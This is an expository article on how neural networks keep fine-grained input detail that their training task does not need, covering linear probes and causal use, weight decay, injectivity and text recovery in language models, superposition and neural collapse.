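# Unused fine-grained features in neural networks and their effects on reliability

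## What it means for a feature to be unused

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets these weights using example data. Trained networks often hold more information about their inputs than their task requires. A network trained only to tell dogs from cats may still compute different internal values for a Labrador and a poodle. A language model, which learns by predicting the next word of a text, may keep track of facts that the next word does not depend on. This extra information may have no effect, but it may also change the output on unfamiliar inputs or give an attacker something to exploit. Distinguishing these cases requires using the word "unused" carefully.

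### Representations, readouts and probes

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the new list on. The list a layer produces is its representation of the input. A feature is a property of the input that one can read from a representation, usually along a single direction. The further the representation extends in that direction, the more of the property the input has. A fine-grained feature separates inputs that the training objective treats as the same. For example, breed is a fine-grained feature in a network trained only to tell dogs from cats.

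Training uses a loss L, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the right answers. Gradient descent calculates how L would change if each weight w changed slightly, then moves w a small step in the direction that lowers L. With a step size η (the learning rate), the update is w ← w − η ∂L/∂w. Many training recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so the update becomes w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η ∂L/∂w, where λ sets the strength of the shrinking. Weight decay shrinks a weight even when the loss does not depend on it.

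The final layer, the readout, turns the last representation into an output. In a language model it holds one row of weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), and a token's score is the dot product of its row with the representation. A layer may multiply some directions in the representation it receives by zero. These directions form the layer's null space, and the layer does not pass on anything the representation holds along them.

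The same representation can give different answers under different readouts. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with saved copies of Pythia, a family of open language models. Early in training, the one-billion-parameter Pythia completed "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers kept its internal state but swapped in the readout from the end of training, the answer became "are". Over a set of such sentences, the swap raised accuracy from 80 to 92.5 per cent. However, the gain vanished when they first rotated the late readout to line up with the early one, so the swap alone is weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from a larger Pythia model. By training step 512, a separate classifier could tell almost perfectly from the internal state whether the subject was singular or plural, while the model's own choice of verb was still at chance.

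A classifier of that kind is a linear probe, a simple linear model that researchers fit to a frozen network's representations to predict a property. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable, but the network itself may not use it. To find out, researchers change the feature inside the network and watch the output. If the output changes accordingly, the feature is causally used. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish forming a representation from using it, and criticize the literature for often conflating the two. The distinction is old in probing research, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out, and it matters in practice. In the small reasoning networks studied in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), removing features that probes could read often had little more effect than removing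 random directions.

### A two-number example

Suppose the last representation of a dog-and-cat classifier has two numbers, (h1, h2). The first stores species, 1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The second stores breed within the species. The readout multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results, and a positive total means "dog".

| Animal | (h1, h2) | Output with readout (1, 0) | Output with readout (1, 0.1) |
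|---|---|---|---|
| Labrador | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.1 |
| Poodle | (1, −1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| Siamese | (−1, 1) | −1 | −0.9 |
| Persian | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.1 |

With the readout (1, 0), a probe can perfectly decode the dogs' breed from the sign of h2 alone. Yet the Labrador and the poodle get the same output. Changing the poodle's h2 from −1 to 1, or to 1,000, leaves its output unchanged because the h2 direction lies in the null space of the readout.

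If the readout is instead (1, 0.1), the same intervention moves the poodle's output from 0.9 to 1.1, so breed is causally used, but only slightly. The network still classifies every animal in the table correctly, so accuracy on these animals would not distinguish the two readouts. The difference appears under distribution shift, when inputs are unlike the training data. A dog of an unfamiliar breed that produces h2 = −12 gets an output of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 and is classified as a cat. No value of h2 could cause that error with the readout (1, 0).

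### Four senses of "unused"

Researchers call a feature irrelevant, useless or unused on at least four different grounds.

A feature can be unused in the sense that the label does not depend on it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained networks to name one of the three. For a network trained to name shapes, colour was therefore uncorrelated with the right answer. Breed is a slightly different case, since knowing that an animal is a Labrador tells you that it is a dog, but the label "dog" does not depend on which breed of dog it is. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (2023) examines image classifiers that were trained on coarse labels and still represented some of the finer categories separately. In both cases the irrelevance is a property of the task, so one can establish it without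 examining the network's internals.

*The readout does not use the feature.* This is a property of one trained network, as in the example of h2 with the readout (1, 0). A classifier readout that turns 1,000 numbers into ten scores has a null space of at least 990 dimensions, which leaves many directions that don't affect the scores. A language model usually has more tokens to score than its representation has numbers, so its readout may have no exact null space, only directions with little effect. For a feature in a middle layer, everything downstream acts as the readout. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that later layers can collapse a separation that was clear halfway through the network. Because those layers are nonlinear, there is no single matrix whose null space can be inspected, so finding out whether the feature is used requires intervening on it.

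A feature can be unused in the sense that the next word does not depend on it. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) calls a feature useless at a given point in a text if some optimal predictor of the next token does not compute it. One of its examples is a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, where many discs do not affect which moves are legal now but may matter three moves later. So the training objective may well reward a feature at one point in a text even if it is useless at another. The actual network may also use a feature at a point where it is useless in this sense, because the definition requires only that some optimal predictor can do without it.

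A feature can be unused because the training data never vary along it. If one corner pixel is black in every training photograph, for example, training cannot reveal what the network does when that pixel is white. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) analyses this case for networks with one hidden layer. The gradient for each neuron's input weights is a weighted sum of the training inputs. If every training input is zero along some direction, so is the sum, and gradient descent never changes the weights along that direction. They keep their random starting values, so the output can respond when an input does vary that way. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the response. Real images meet the condition only roughly. In MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels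 each, 86 directions hold 90 per cent of the variation, and the remaining directions hold the other 10 per cent.

A feature can be unused in one of these senses and not in another. With the readout (1, 0.1), breed affects the output even though it is irrelevant to the label. In the early Pythia model, by contrast, the correct verb depended on the subject's number, which the internal state encoded but the readout did not yet express. A direction along which the training data never vary may also have a large effect on the output, because nothing in training corrected that effect. Only an experiment on the network can support the claim that it does not use a feature, which is different from the claim that the task does not need the feature.

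### Why training does not simply delete the detail

Rofin and colleagues ask why language models keep more than what lowers the training loss, although they call it reasonable to expect otherwise. That expectation also has theoretical support. In 2015 Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed that a network first fits its labels and then goes through a compression phase, in which it discards information about the input that the labels do not require. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes the theory and its early confirmation in simple networks. Later results, which *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) traces, are mixed. In 2018 Saxe and colleagues found no compression phase in networks with the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A year later Gabrié and colleagues did find compression with ReLU, on tasks that mixed relevant and irrelevant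 information. The studies estimated information in different ways, which may account for some of the disagreement.

The two-number example shows why compression is not automatic. Gradient descent can change h2 only through h2's effect on the output y, which is proportional to h2's readout weight, w2: ∂L/∂h2 = w2 · ∂L/∂y. When w2 = 0, this gradient is zero. The loss also has no penalty for storing breed, so it produces no gradient that would remove breed from h2.

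With w2 = 0.1, the average loss over the four animals rises only slightly, from 0.3133 to 0.3142, under the usual logistic loss of log(1 + e^(−y)) for a dog and log(1 + e^y) for a cat. Gradient descent can reverse this increase by lowering w2 back towards zero, which leaves the representation of breed unchanged. The gradients on the representation itself do little to erase breed. Per unit of learning rate, a gradient step on each dog's own loss would raise the Labrador's h2 by about 0.025 and the poodle's by about 0.029, so the gap between them barely closes.

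Only something other than the loss can remove an unused feature, and weight decay is the obvious candidate. If the readout is (1, 0), the output ignores h2, so weights that only help compute h2 receive no gradient from the loss and weight decay steadily shrinks them. If ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient, is 0.0001, about 37 per cent of their size remains after 10,000 steps. In a real network, the same weights usually help compute other things, and the gradient from the loss then counteracts the decay.

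In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) prove a general version of this for two-layer networks without nonlinearities. They sort input directions into relevant ones, irrelevant ones that vary in the data but don't affect the answer, and unobserved ones that never vary. They then describe every setting of the weights that reaches the lowest possible loss. Most of these settings allow almost any internal representation, because the second layer can cancel whatever the first layer adds. To illustrate this, they arrange the representations of a set of items into the outline of an elephant without changing the network's outputs. Of the families of solutions they compare, only the one with the smallest total squared weights removes both the irrelevant and the unobserved directions.

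Braun and colleagues also found that requiring robustness to noise in the weights favours the leaner solutions, which drop the irrelevant directions but may still respond to unobserved ones. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noise in the inputs does not favour them. The proofs do not address which solution gradient descent reaches, and the full catalogue of solutions exists only for the linear case. In a nonlinear digit classifier, the researchers could still redraw the representations as two elephants without changing any predicted label in the training set. We can therefore infer very little from a low loss about how much unused detail a network stores.

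### The dispute over what a feature is

Talk of features assumes that there are distinct features to count. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised the view that networks represent features as directions, and that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions. They acknowledged that they had no satisfactory definition of a feature, and provisionally defined one as a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron.

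Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the view, on which every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form looks false. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and some recurrent networks (an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time) encode an item's position in concentric layers. The weak form is hard to refute, because a defender can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the linear features. A probe can also miss information that a network has if it is trained on categories the network doesn't use. In a network that had learned Othello, probes distinguished black discs from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but "mine" from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy.

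In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They also mention a more radical doubt, that some features may be by-products of a computation rather than objects the network stores. Their own definition requires a feature to be causally relevant to the network's behaviour. By that definition no feature can be inert, so breed is not a feature under the readout (1, 0).

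Research on unused detail needs the looser definition, on which a feature only has to be readable, because a stricter one would exclude some of the features being studied. It requires only that some properties be readable from some representations, not the strong form of the linear view, provided that each claim specifies the network, layer, property and data, as Lee and colleagues recommend. A failed probe shows only that the property is not readable in that way at that layer. The network may still encode it in a curved arrangement, or under another description, as with the Othello discs.

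## Detail present before training and what gradient descent does with it

### What an untrained network passes on

Before training, a network's weights are random, but the network already passes on much of the information in its input. Suppose the first layer multiplies an input of 100 numbers by a random matrix with 300 rows. Each of the 300 results is a different weighted sum of the same inputs. ReLU then sets about half of these results, the negative ones, to zero, but the remaining 150 or so are still enough to solve for the 100 inputs. The network loses a lot of information only where a layer is narrower than its input or averages neighbouring values, as layers in many image networks do.

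Hermann and Lampinen measured how much detail survives in real designs by fitting linear probes to the upper layers of two untrained image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50. On images that combined a shape, a texture and a colour, the probes decoded all three well above chance, and they decoded colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer (a layer that applies the same small filters all over the image). In another set, each image showed a large letter built out of small copies of a different letter. Probes on the same layer identified the large or the small letter more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 4.3 per cent for guessing. Accuracy fell in AlexNet's later layers, which the researchers had made narrow, and was about 25 per cent in ResNet-50.

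A probe that reads breed from a trained dog-and-cat classifier may be reading information that random weights would also have passed on. To show that training created a feature, researchers have to run the same probe on the untrained network.

### Different texts get different internal states

A much stronger result holds for language models, both before and after training. Most language models are transformers, which process a text token by token. At each position, a mechanism called attention mixes in a weighted average of information from earlier positions. The model then predicts the next token from its representation at the last position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never produce the same last representation. A function is injective if it never sends two inputs to the same output.

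The theorem needs four assumptions:

- The vocabulary and the maximum length of a text are finite.
- Every component of the network is real-analytic, which means that near any point it equals a power series. Common smooth activations such as GELU qualify. ReLU, which has a corner at zero, does not.
- The starting weights come from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.
- Training takes a finite number of gradient steps, with a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each step may use any selection of the training data.

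The proof fixes two texts, s and s′, and treats the weights θ as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two last representations, which is zero exactly when the texts collide. Because the network is analytic, so is h, and an analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, just as a curve has zero area. For example, if there were only one weight and h(θ) were (θ² − 2)², the texts would collide only at θ = √2 and θ = −√2, and a random draw from a Gaussian would hit one of those values with probability zero.

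To show that h is not zero everywhere, it is enough to find one setting of the weights that separates the two texts. If the texts differ at the last token, one can switch off everything except that token's input vector and its position. If they differ earlier, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where they differ. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the union of their collision sets also has no volume.

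Training also leaves the weights outside the collision set with probability one. A gradient step sends θ to θ − η∇L(θ). It can move a whole region of starting points onto a set without volume only if its Jacobian determinant, the factor by which it stretches or shrinks volume, is zero throughout that region. Nikolaou and colleagues show that this determinant is analytic and not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set without volume. The weights therefore still have a continuous distribution after each step, and the probability that they land in the collision set remains zero. Someone can build a colliding model by hand, for example by giving two words the same input vector, but random starting weights and ordinary training will not produce one.

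Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six models or model families, including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They compared every pair among 100,000 texts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, about five billion pairs, and counted two texts as colliding if their representations were within 0.000001 of each other. No pair collided in any layer. In the last layer of the eight-billion-parameter Llama, the closest two texts were 0.62 apart. The researchers then took the ten texts with the closest representations, added every possible next token to each, and compared the results. This gave 343 billion more pairs per model, and none collided. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

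One of their tests took 10,000 different 50-token passages and followed each with the same words, "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage is about, so the passage doesn't help predict it. Yet in the last layer of Llama, the closest two representations were 6.2 apart, compared with 0.05 in the first layer. The network kept traces of the irrelevant passage up to the point where it predicts the next word.

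### Recovering the text

If every text has its own representation, someone with the representation and a copy of the model can in principle work out the text. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this one token at a time, but it needs the representations at every position of some layer. The representation at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces that representation. Once the first token is known, the representation at the second position depends only on the second token, so the algorithm can find each later token in the same way. A text of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens takes at most T × V trials.

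In practice SIPIT tries far fewer candidates, because it uses gradients to choose which to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took more than an hour. On versions of Llama and Mistral with weights rounded to four bits, SIPIT also recovered every token, after trying about 0.2 per cent of the vocabulary per token.

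Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined where such recovery fails. Their method searches continuously for an input vector that reproduces the observed representation, and picks a real token close to that vector only at the end. On ten-token prompts, it recovered the exact text from GPT-2 Small 66.9 per cent of the time, and 97.5 per cent when the search ran longer and tested more candidates. The errors were concentrated on the most common words and punctuation marks, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma, because their input vectors lie close together. The method recovered names, digits and technical terms almost perfectly. SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts used to compare the two methods, so the failures came from the search and not from missing information. SIPIT was also about 47 times faster than the more accurate version of Słowikowski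 and Majewski's method.

Both methods require the model's weights and the representations at all positions. The theorem implies that the last representation alone identifies the whole text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient algorithm for that case to future work.

### Differences too small to matter

Injectivity only guarantees that different inputs get different representations, and the theorem sets no lower limit on how much they differ. The difference could be as small as 10⁻³⁰, which a computer that stores 16 bits per number cannot keep and a later layer could hardly use.

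Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had already proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that the gap can become arbitrarily small. They compared a text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. If the influence of a token's position fades with distance, the two last representations converge as the text grows, because attention averages over the tokens. Suppose attention gives equal weight to every position, and the text is a zero followed by 600 ones. The average is 600/601, or about 0.9983. The number format bfloat16, which many language models use, has no value between 0.9961 and 1, so the computer rounds the average to 1, the same result it would get without the zero.

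This does not contradict the theorem, which covers texts up to a fixed maximum length and assumes exact arithmetic. It does show that results proved for exact arithmetic guarantee little in practice. When Barbero and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, it began to answer "one" once the row was about 300 digits long. A hint to check carefully made the answers much better, so the zero was probably still available somewhere in the network, and the error need not have come from the limit in the theorem. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) has since proved a related continuity property for transformers of this kind without relying on a repeated last token.

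von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, asks how large the gaps are. Call the smallest distance between any two representations in a set the margin, m. If nothing moves a representation by as much as m/2, no two of them can merge. Rounding each of d numbers to a grid with spacing δ moves a representation by at most √d · δ/2, so no collision can occur as long as δ < m/√d. The representations in the eight-billion-parameter Llama have 4,096 numbers, and the smallest last-layer distance that Nikolaou and colleagues found was 0.62, so a grid finer than 0.62/64, or roughly 0.01, would keep all of their texts apart. In the first layer, where the smallest distance was 0.001, the grid would have to be about 600 times finer.

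In tests on Llama 3 and Qwen models, von Strauss found no collisions at normal precision or when he rounded the representations to eight bits. When he rounded them to four bits, a few appeared, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues saw none at four bits, but they rounded the weights rather than the representations. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network, which can still produce finely graded representations.

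In the same study, von Strauss found that distances between representations grow with depth, but the representation vectors also get longer, and correcting for their length removed most of the growth. The growth is therefore weak evidence that later layers separate texts better. He also found that the most similar pairs of texts move closer together in longer contexts, relative to the number of tokens on which they differ. This may be partly due to the measure, since longer texts can differ on more tokens.

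Whether a gap between two representations is too small depends on what the rest of the network does with it. *TIDE* (2026) reports that in a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model, certain pairs of tokens keep nearly the same representation through almost all the layers when one replaces the other in a sentence. Numbers are the worst case, and their representations remain close even in the last layer. For a later layer to treat such a pair differently, its output must change very sharply in response to a tiny difference, which also makes the layer unstable on other inputs.

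The theorem therefore shows only that ordinary training does not completely erase the difference between two texts. Whether the difference remains large enough for a probe to detect, or for the network to use, depends on how training changes the weights.

### What the gradient cannot change

As the previous section explained, the gradient for the weights w of a first-layer neuron is a weighted sum of the training inputs:

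∂L/∂w = Σᵢ gᵢ xᵢ.

Here xᵢ is training input i, and gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to z = w · xᵢ + b, the neuron's value before its activation function is applied. The constant b is called the bias. Let w⊥ be the part of w that is orthogonal to every training input. No update changes w⊥, and because w⊥ · xᵢ = 0 for every i, w⊥ doesn't affect the network's output on any training input.

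For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same brightness in every training image, and a neuron's weights for them start at 0.5 and 0.1. Each update adds the same amount to both weights. After a million steps they may be 2.5 and 2.1, but the difference is still 0.4, which was set by the random initialization. If a new image brightens the first pixel by 1 and darkens the second by 1, the neuron's weighted sum z changes by 0.4. That response was never tested during training, and a later section discusses whether attackers can exploit such directions.

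The result is exact for plain gradient descent, with or without batches or momentum (a running average of past gradients). Adam, a variant that rescales each weight's step separately, can change w⊥. In deeper layers, the same formula holds with the previous layer's representations in place of x. Those representations change during training, so a direction orthogonal to all of them at one step may not be at the next.

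In plain gradient descent, only weight decay acts on w⊥, so after t steps

w⊥(t) = (1 − ηλ)ᵗ w⊥(0).

With a learning rate of η = 0.1 and a decay coefficient of λ = 0.0005, the factor is 0.99995 per step.

| Steps | Share of w⊥ that remains |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 61% |
| 50,000 | 8.2% |
| 100,000 | 0.67% |

Halving w⊥ takes about 13,900 steps. Most training runs also gradually lower the learning rate, which slows the decay. If η falls steadily from 0.1 to zero over 100,000 steps, w⊥ decays as much as it would in 50,000 steps at the full rate, and 8.2 per cent of it remains. A short run, or one with weak decay, therefore ends with much of its random start intact, and even a long run never brings w⊥ to exactly zero.

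The derivation covers directions along which the training data never vary. Breed does vary across the dogs in the training photographs, so the weights that compute it are not orthogonal to the inputs. A small gᵢ keeps these weights from changing much. If no later layer responds to a neuron, then gᵢ = 0 for every example and the neuron's weights do not change, as with h2 under the readout (1, 0). Gradient descent therefore leaves weights unchanged if the data never vary along their direction or if the output never responds to them, and it can change them in all other cases.

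### Noise and small starting weights

Training normally uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples. Each batch gives a slightly different gradient, and this noise simplifies networks. *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) starts from settings of the weights that SGD cannot leave. If all the weights into and out of a neuron are zero, and its activation function gives zero for zero, then every gradient for those weights is zero and they stay at zero. Likewise, if two neurons in a layer have identical weights in and out, they receive identical updates and stay identical. A network in one of these settings behaves like a smaller network.

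SGD does not usually start in such a setting, but noise can draw it towards one. Near a dead neuron the noise is proportional to the size of the weights, so each step multiplies them by a random factor. This can shrink a typical weight even when the average factor is above 1. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chance. The average factor is 1.05, but one step up and one step down multiply the weight by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so after 100 steps a typical run has about half a per cent of its starting weight left. The average across runs grows only because the weight becomes enormous in a few of them.

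For a single weight θ with a trap at zero, Chen and colleagues derive the condition

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

Here L″(0) is the curvature of the loss at zero, which is positive if the loss pushes the weight back towards zero, and D″(0) measures how fast the gradient noise grows as the weight moves away from zero. D is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so high learning rates and small batches make collapse more likely. With enough noise, SGD can settle at zero even where a larger weight would lower the loss. If changing the weight neither raises nor lowers the loss overall, L″(0) = 0, and any noise that grows with distance from zero is enough. This suggests that neurons carrying irrelevant detail are among the easier ones to lose, provided the output responds to them, because otherwise they have no gradient and so no gradient noise. Chen and colleagues found vanishing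 and duplicate neurons in trained deep networks, which confirms that the collapse happens, but a neuron can vanish whether or not the detail it carried was relevant.

Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020), in *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, tracked irrelevant detail in an image classifier during training. They trained ResNet-18 on the ten kinds of object in the CIFAR-10 photographs, but labelled each photograph only by whether its class number was odd or even. At intervals, they trained a small separate network to identify the exact class from the classifier's last representation. The information this second network could extract rose early in the classifier's training and fell again around the hundredth pass through the data.

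The measure used by Kleinman and colleagues also helps with the dispute over compression described in the previous section. If a network gives every input its own representation, an exact measure of information shows no loss, however close together the representations are. Kleinman and colleagues instead measure usable information, the uncertainty about a property that a decoder of limited power can remove. By this measure, such a network can still discard detail. Their results support a compression phase under certain conditions. In a simpler task, a network had to output a direction and did not need a colour after using it. Usable information about the colour fell to nearly zero in the last layer when training began from random weights, but some remained if the researchers had first trained the network to output the colour. They attribute the loss to SGD with a high learning rate and small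 batches, which agrees with the analysis by Chen and colleagues.

The size of the starting weights also affects how a network learns. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews work on two ways a network can learn the same task. If the starting weights are large, the hidden layer already responds strongly to everything in the input, and training mostly adjusts the readout. This is called lazy learning. If they are small, the hidden layer has to change a great deal before the network produces useful outputs, and it builds a representation that suits the task. This is called rich learning.

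In one experiment, the inputs were blobs that varied in horizontal and vertical position, and a cue indicated which dimension was relevant. After lazy learning, the hidden layer still represented the blobs in their original grid, whereas after rich learning it had compressed whichever dimension was irrelevant under the current cue.

Part of the difference comes from the relative size of the learned and initial weights. Suppose training builds task-related weights of about 1. If the random starting weights were about 0.01, what remains of them contributes a hundredth as much as the learned part and may be too weak for a noisy probe to detect. If they were about 1, the leftover detail is as strong as the signal. Large changes in representation therefore make irrelevant detail relatively weaker, even where the gradient never acts on it.

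More recent work treats lazy and rich learning as ends of a scale. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers at many points on this scale by varying how fast the inner layers learn relative to the readout. They measured how easily the clouds of representations for different classes can be separated, which depends on how wide each cloud is and in how many directions it spreads. Richer learning increased separability. Training also passed through distinct stages, and networks at different points on the scale improved separability through different geometric changes. The richness of learning therefore does not determine how much variation within a class survives. Neural collapse is the extreme case, in which that variation nearly disappears from the last layer.

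### Irrelevant features before and after training

The effects described so far oppose one another, so how much detail remains has to be measured. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify objects by either shape, texture or colour, then repeated the probes they had run on the untrained networks. Training made the feature used for classification easier to decode, unless it had already been perfectly decodable. The features not needed for the task became harder to decode than before training, but decoding accuracy stayed above chance. As in the untrained networks, these features were easiest to decode from AlexNet's last convolutional layer and harder to decode from later layers.

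Training therefore partly suppressed irrelevant features. The experiment can't separate the causes, because the networks were trained with weight decay, batch noise and narrow final layers together. AlexNet's last hidden layers had only 29 neurons in the version trained on shapes, textures and colours, and Hermann and Lampinen note that the effect of width has yet to be studied. A linear probe would also miss a feature that training had kept but encoded nonlinearly.

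Their other results show that training can also suppress features that are relevant to the task. In one experiment, two features each predicted the label perfectly (for example, every triangle might be red and every circle blue). The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, which matches how well probes could read each feature before training. The neglected feature sometimes became less readable than it was in the untrained network. In another experiment, on strings of ones and zeros, networks suppressed a feature that predicted the label well but was hard to compute, in favour of an easier one that predicted it less well.

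Which features training suppresses depends on which others the network has learned to rely on, and the random initial weights influence which ones those are. The initial weights also still affect the network's representations after training. When Hermann and Lampinen compared whole patterns of representation, a trained network resembled an untrained one more than it resembled a network that had learned a different task.

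### A feature that is hidden and not deleted

Nobody can follow a single feature through every weight in networks of that size. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built a network small enough to make this possible. It is an autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. The input has 16 features, each present 10 per cent of the time. The hidden layer has only four dimensions, so the features have to share directions, an arrangement known as superposition. In the main experiments, two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions.

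After ordinary training, the researchers added a penalty on the output for B and trained further, holding fixed the encoder, which maps the input to the hidden layer. The output for B fell to zero. They scored it by the probability that a random input with B gets a higher value than a random input without it, where 0.5 is guessing, and the average over 100 networks was 0.505. Restoring only the bias of B's output to its value from before the penalty raised the score to 0.815. The further training had pushed the value before ReLU below zero, where ReLU gives zero, but that value still ranked inputs roughly correctly. The recovery was partial, since the restored output caught 35.5 per cent of the inputs that contained B when the detection threshold allowed about one false alarm in 100.

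A control experiment shows that a larger output does not prove recovery. The researchers replaced B's silenced output with the absolute value of the signal below the threshold, which also made the output respond again. But it responded more strongly to inputs with A than to inputs with B, and the score was 0.159, far worse than guessing.

Because the encoder was fixed, B was bound to remain in the hidden layer. The more informative experiments let the encoder change. Samanta and colleagues took 30 networks in which B was already silent and trained them further in three ways, without weight decay. The table gives the length of B's weights in the encoder and the scores of two probes, one linear and a more flexible one built from decision trees.

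| Further training | Length of B's weights | Linear probe | Tree probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs only, B present in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs only, B always zero | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| Output for B only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

When B was always zero in the data, its weights did not change over 5,000 steps, as the gradient formula predicts. The linear probe still got worse, presumably because the other features' weights changed, which altered how they interfered with B.

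When B did vary, training on the other outputs nearly erased its weights, although no part of the loss concerned B's own output. The features share four dimensions, so B disturbed the reconstruction of the rest. Let v be the direction in which B moves the hidden layer. Under simplifying assumptions, Samanta and colleagues show that the loss on the other n outputs is

L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where σ² is the variance of B and H records how strongly those outputs respond to each direction. If they respond to v, B acts as noise and gradient descent shrinks it. If they do not, the second term is zero and B stays as it is.

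In the two-number example in the previous section, the easiest way to stop breed from disturbing the output was to lower its readout weight. That works when breed has its own direction. When 16 features share four dimensions, ignoring B's direction in the readout would also lose other features, so the only way left to reduce the interference is to shrink B in the encoder. A network with too few dimensions to give each feature its own direction may therefore remove irrelevant detail that one with enough dimensions would leave in place. This is an inference from one small artificial network, and Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave the same way.

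Some detail remained even after the near-erasure. The linear probe did no better than guessing, but the tree probe still scored 0.718. That score fell to 0.506 when the researchers added noise to the hidden layer, a tenth as large as its usual activations before suppression.

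## Subclass differences that survive training on coarse labels

### Neural collapse

Noise, weight decay and a shortage of dimensions can all weaken detail that the labels do not require, such as breed in a dog-and-cat classifier, and long training seems to go further. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image network on seven standard datasets and kept going long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images. In this final phase the last representations settled into a regular pattern, which they named neural collapse:

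- The representations of all training images in a class converge on one point, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from their common centre, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The readout's row of weights for each class comes to point in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the nearest class mean.

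If every dog produced exactly the same representation, no probe could distinguish a Labrador from a poodle. Theory also suggested that representations within a class would become identical. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* explains that several proofs of neural collapse treat the last representation of each training image as freely adjustable during training. The loss then depends only on the labels, so any structure the images have within a class makes no difference.

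To track the collapse, Papyan and colleagues compare two kinds of variation. The matrix Σ_W records how representations vary around their own class mean, and Σ_B records how the class means vary around the overall mean. The within-class measure is

NC1 = (1/C) Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and † marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none. A lower value means stronger collapse. Suppose two class means lie at 1 and −1 on a line, and the members of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then Σ_W is 0.01, Σ_B is 1, and NC1 is 0.005.

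Subclass differences can persist even when NC1 is low. NC1 compares the variation within classes to the distance between them, so a subclass difference can be tiny by this measure and still be easy to detect. If the representations of Labradors and poodles lie 0.02 apart and each breed scatters by only 0.001, a probe can separate the breeds almost perfectly, even though dogs and cats are 100 times further apart.

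The pseudo-inverse also gives no weight to directions along which the class means do not differ. In the two-number example from the first section, the class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so NC1 does not depend on h2. NC1 is exactly zero for the four animals in the table, although a Labrador is as far from a poodle as the average dog is from the average cat. Under complete neural collapse, the readout's rows line up with the class means, so these directions are also the readout's null space. A ResNet-18 with five classes has 512 numbers in its last representation, and its class means can differ along at most four directions, so subclass detail could survive in at least 508 directions without affecting NC1 or the output. The formal definition of neural collapse is stricter, since it requires Σ_W itself to shrink to zero.

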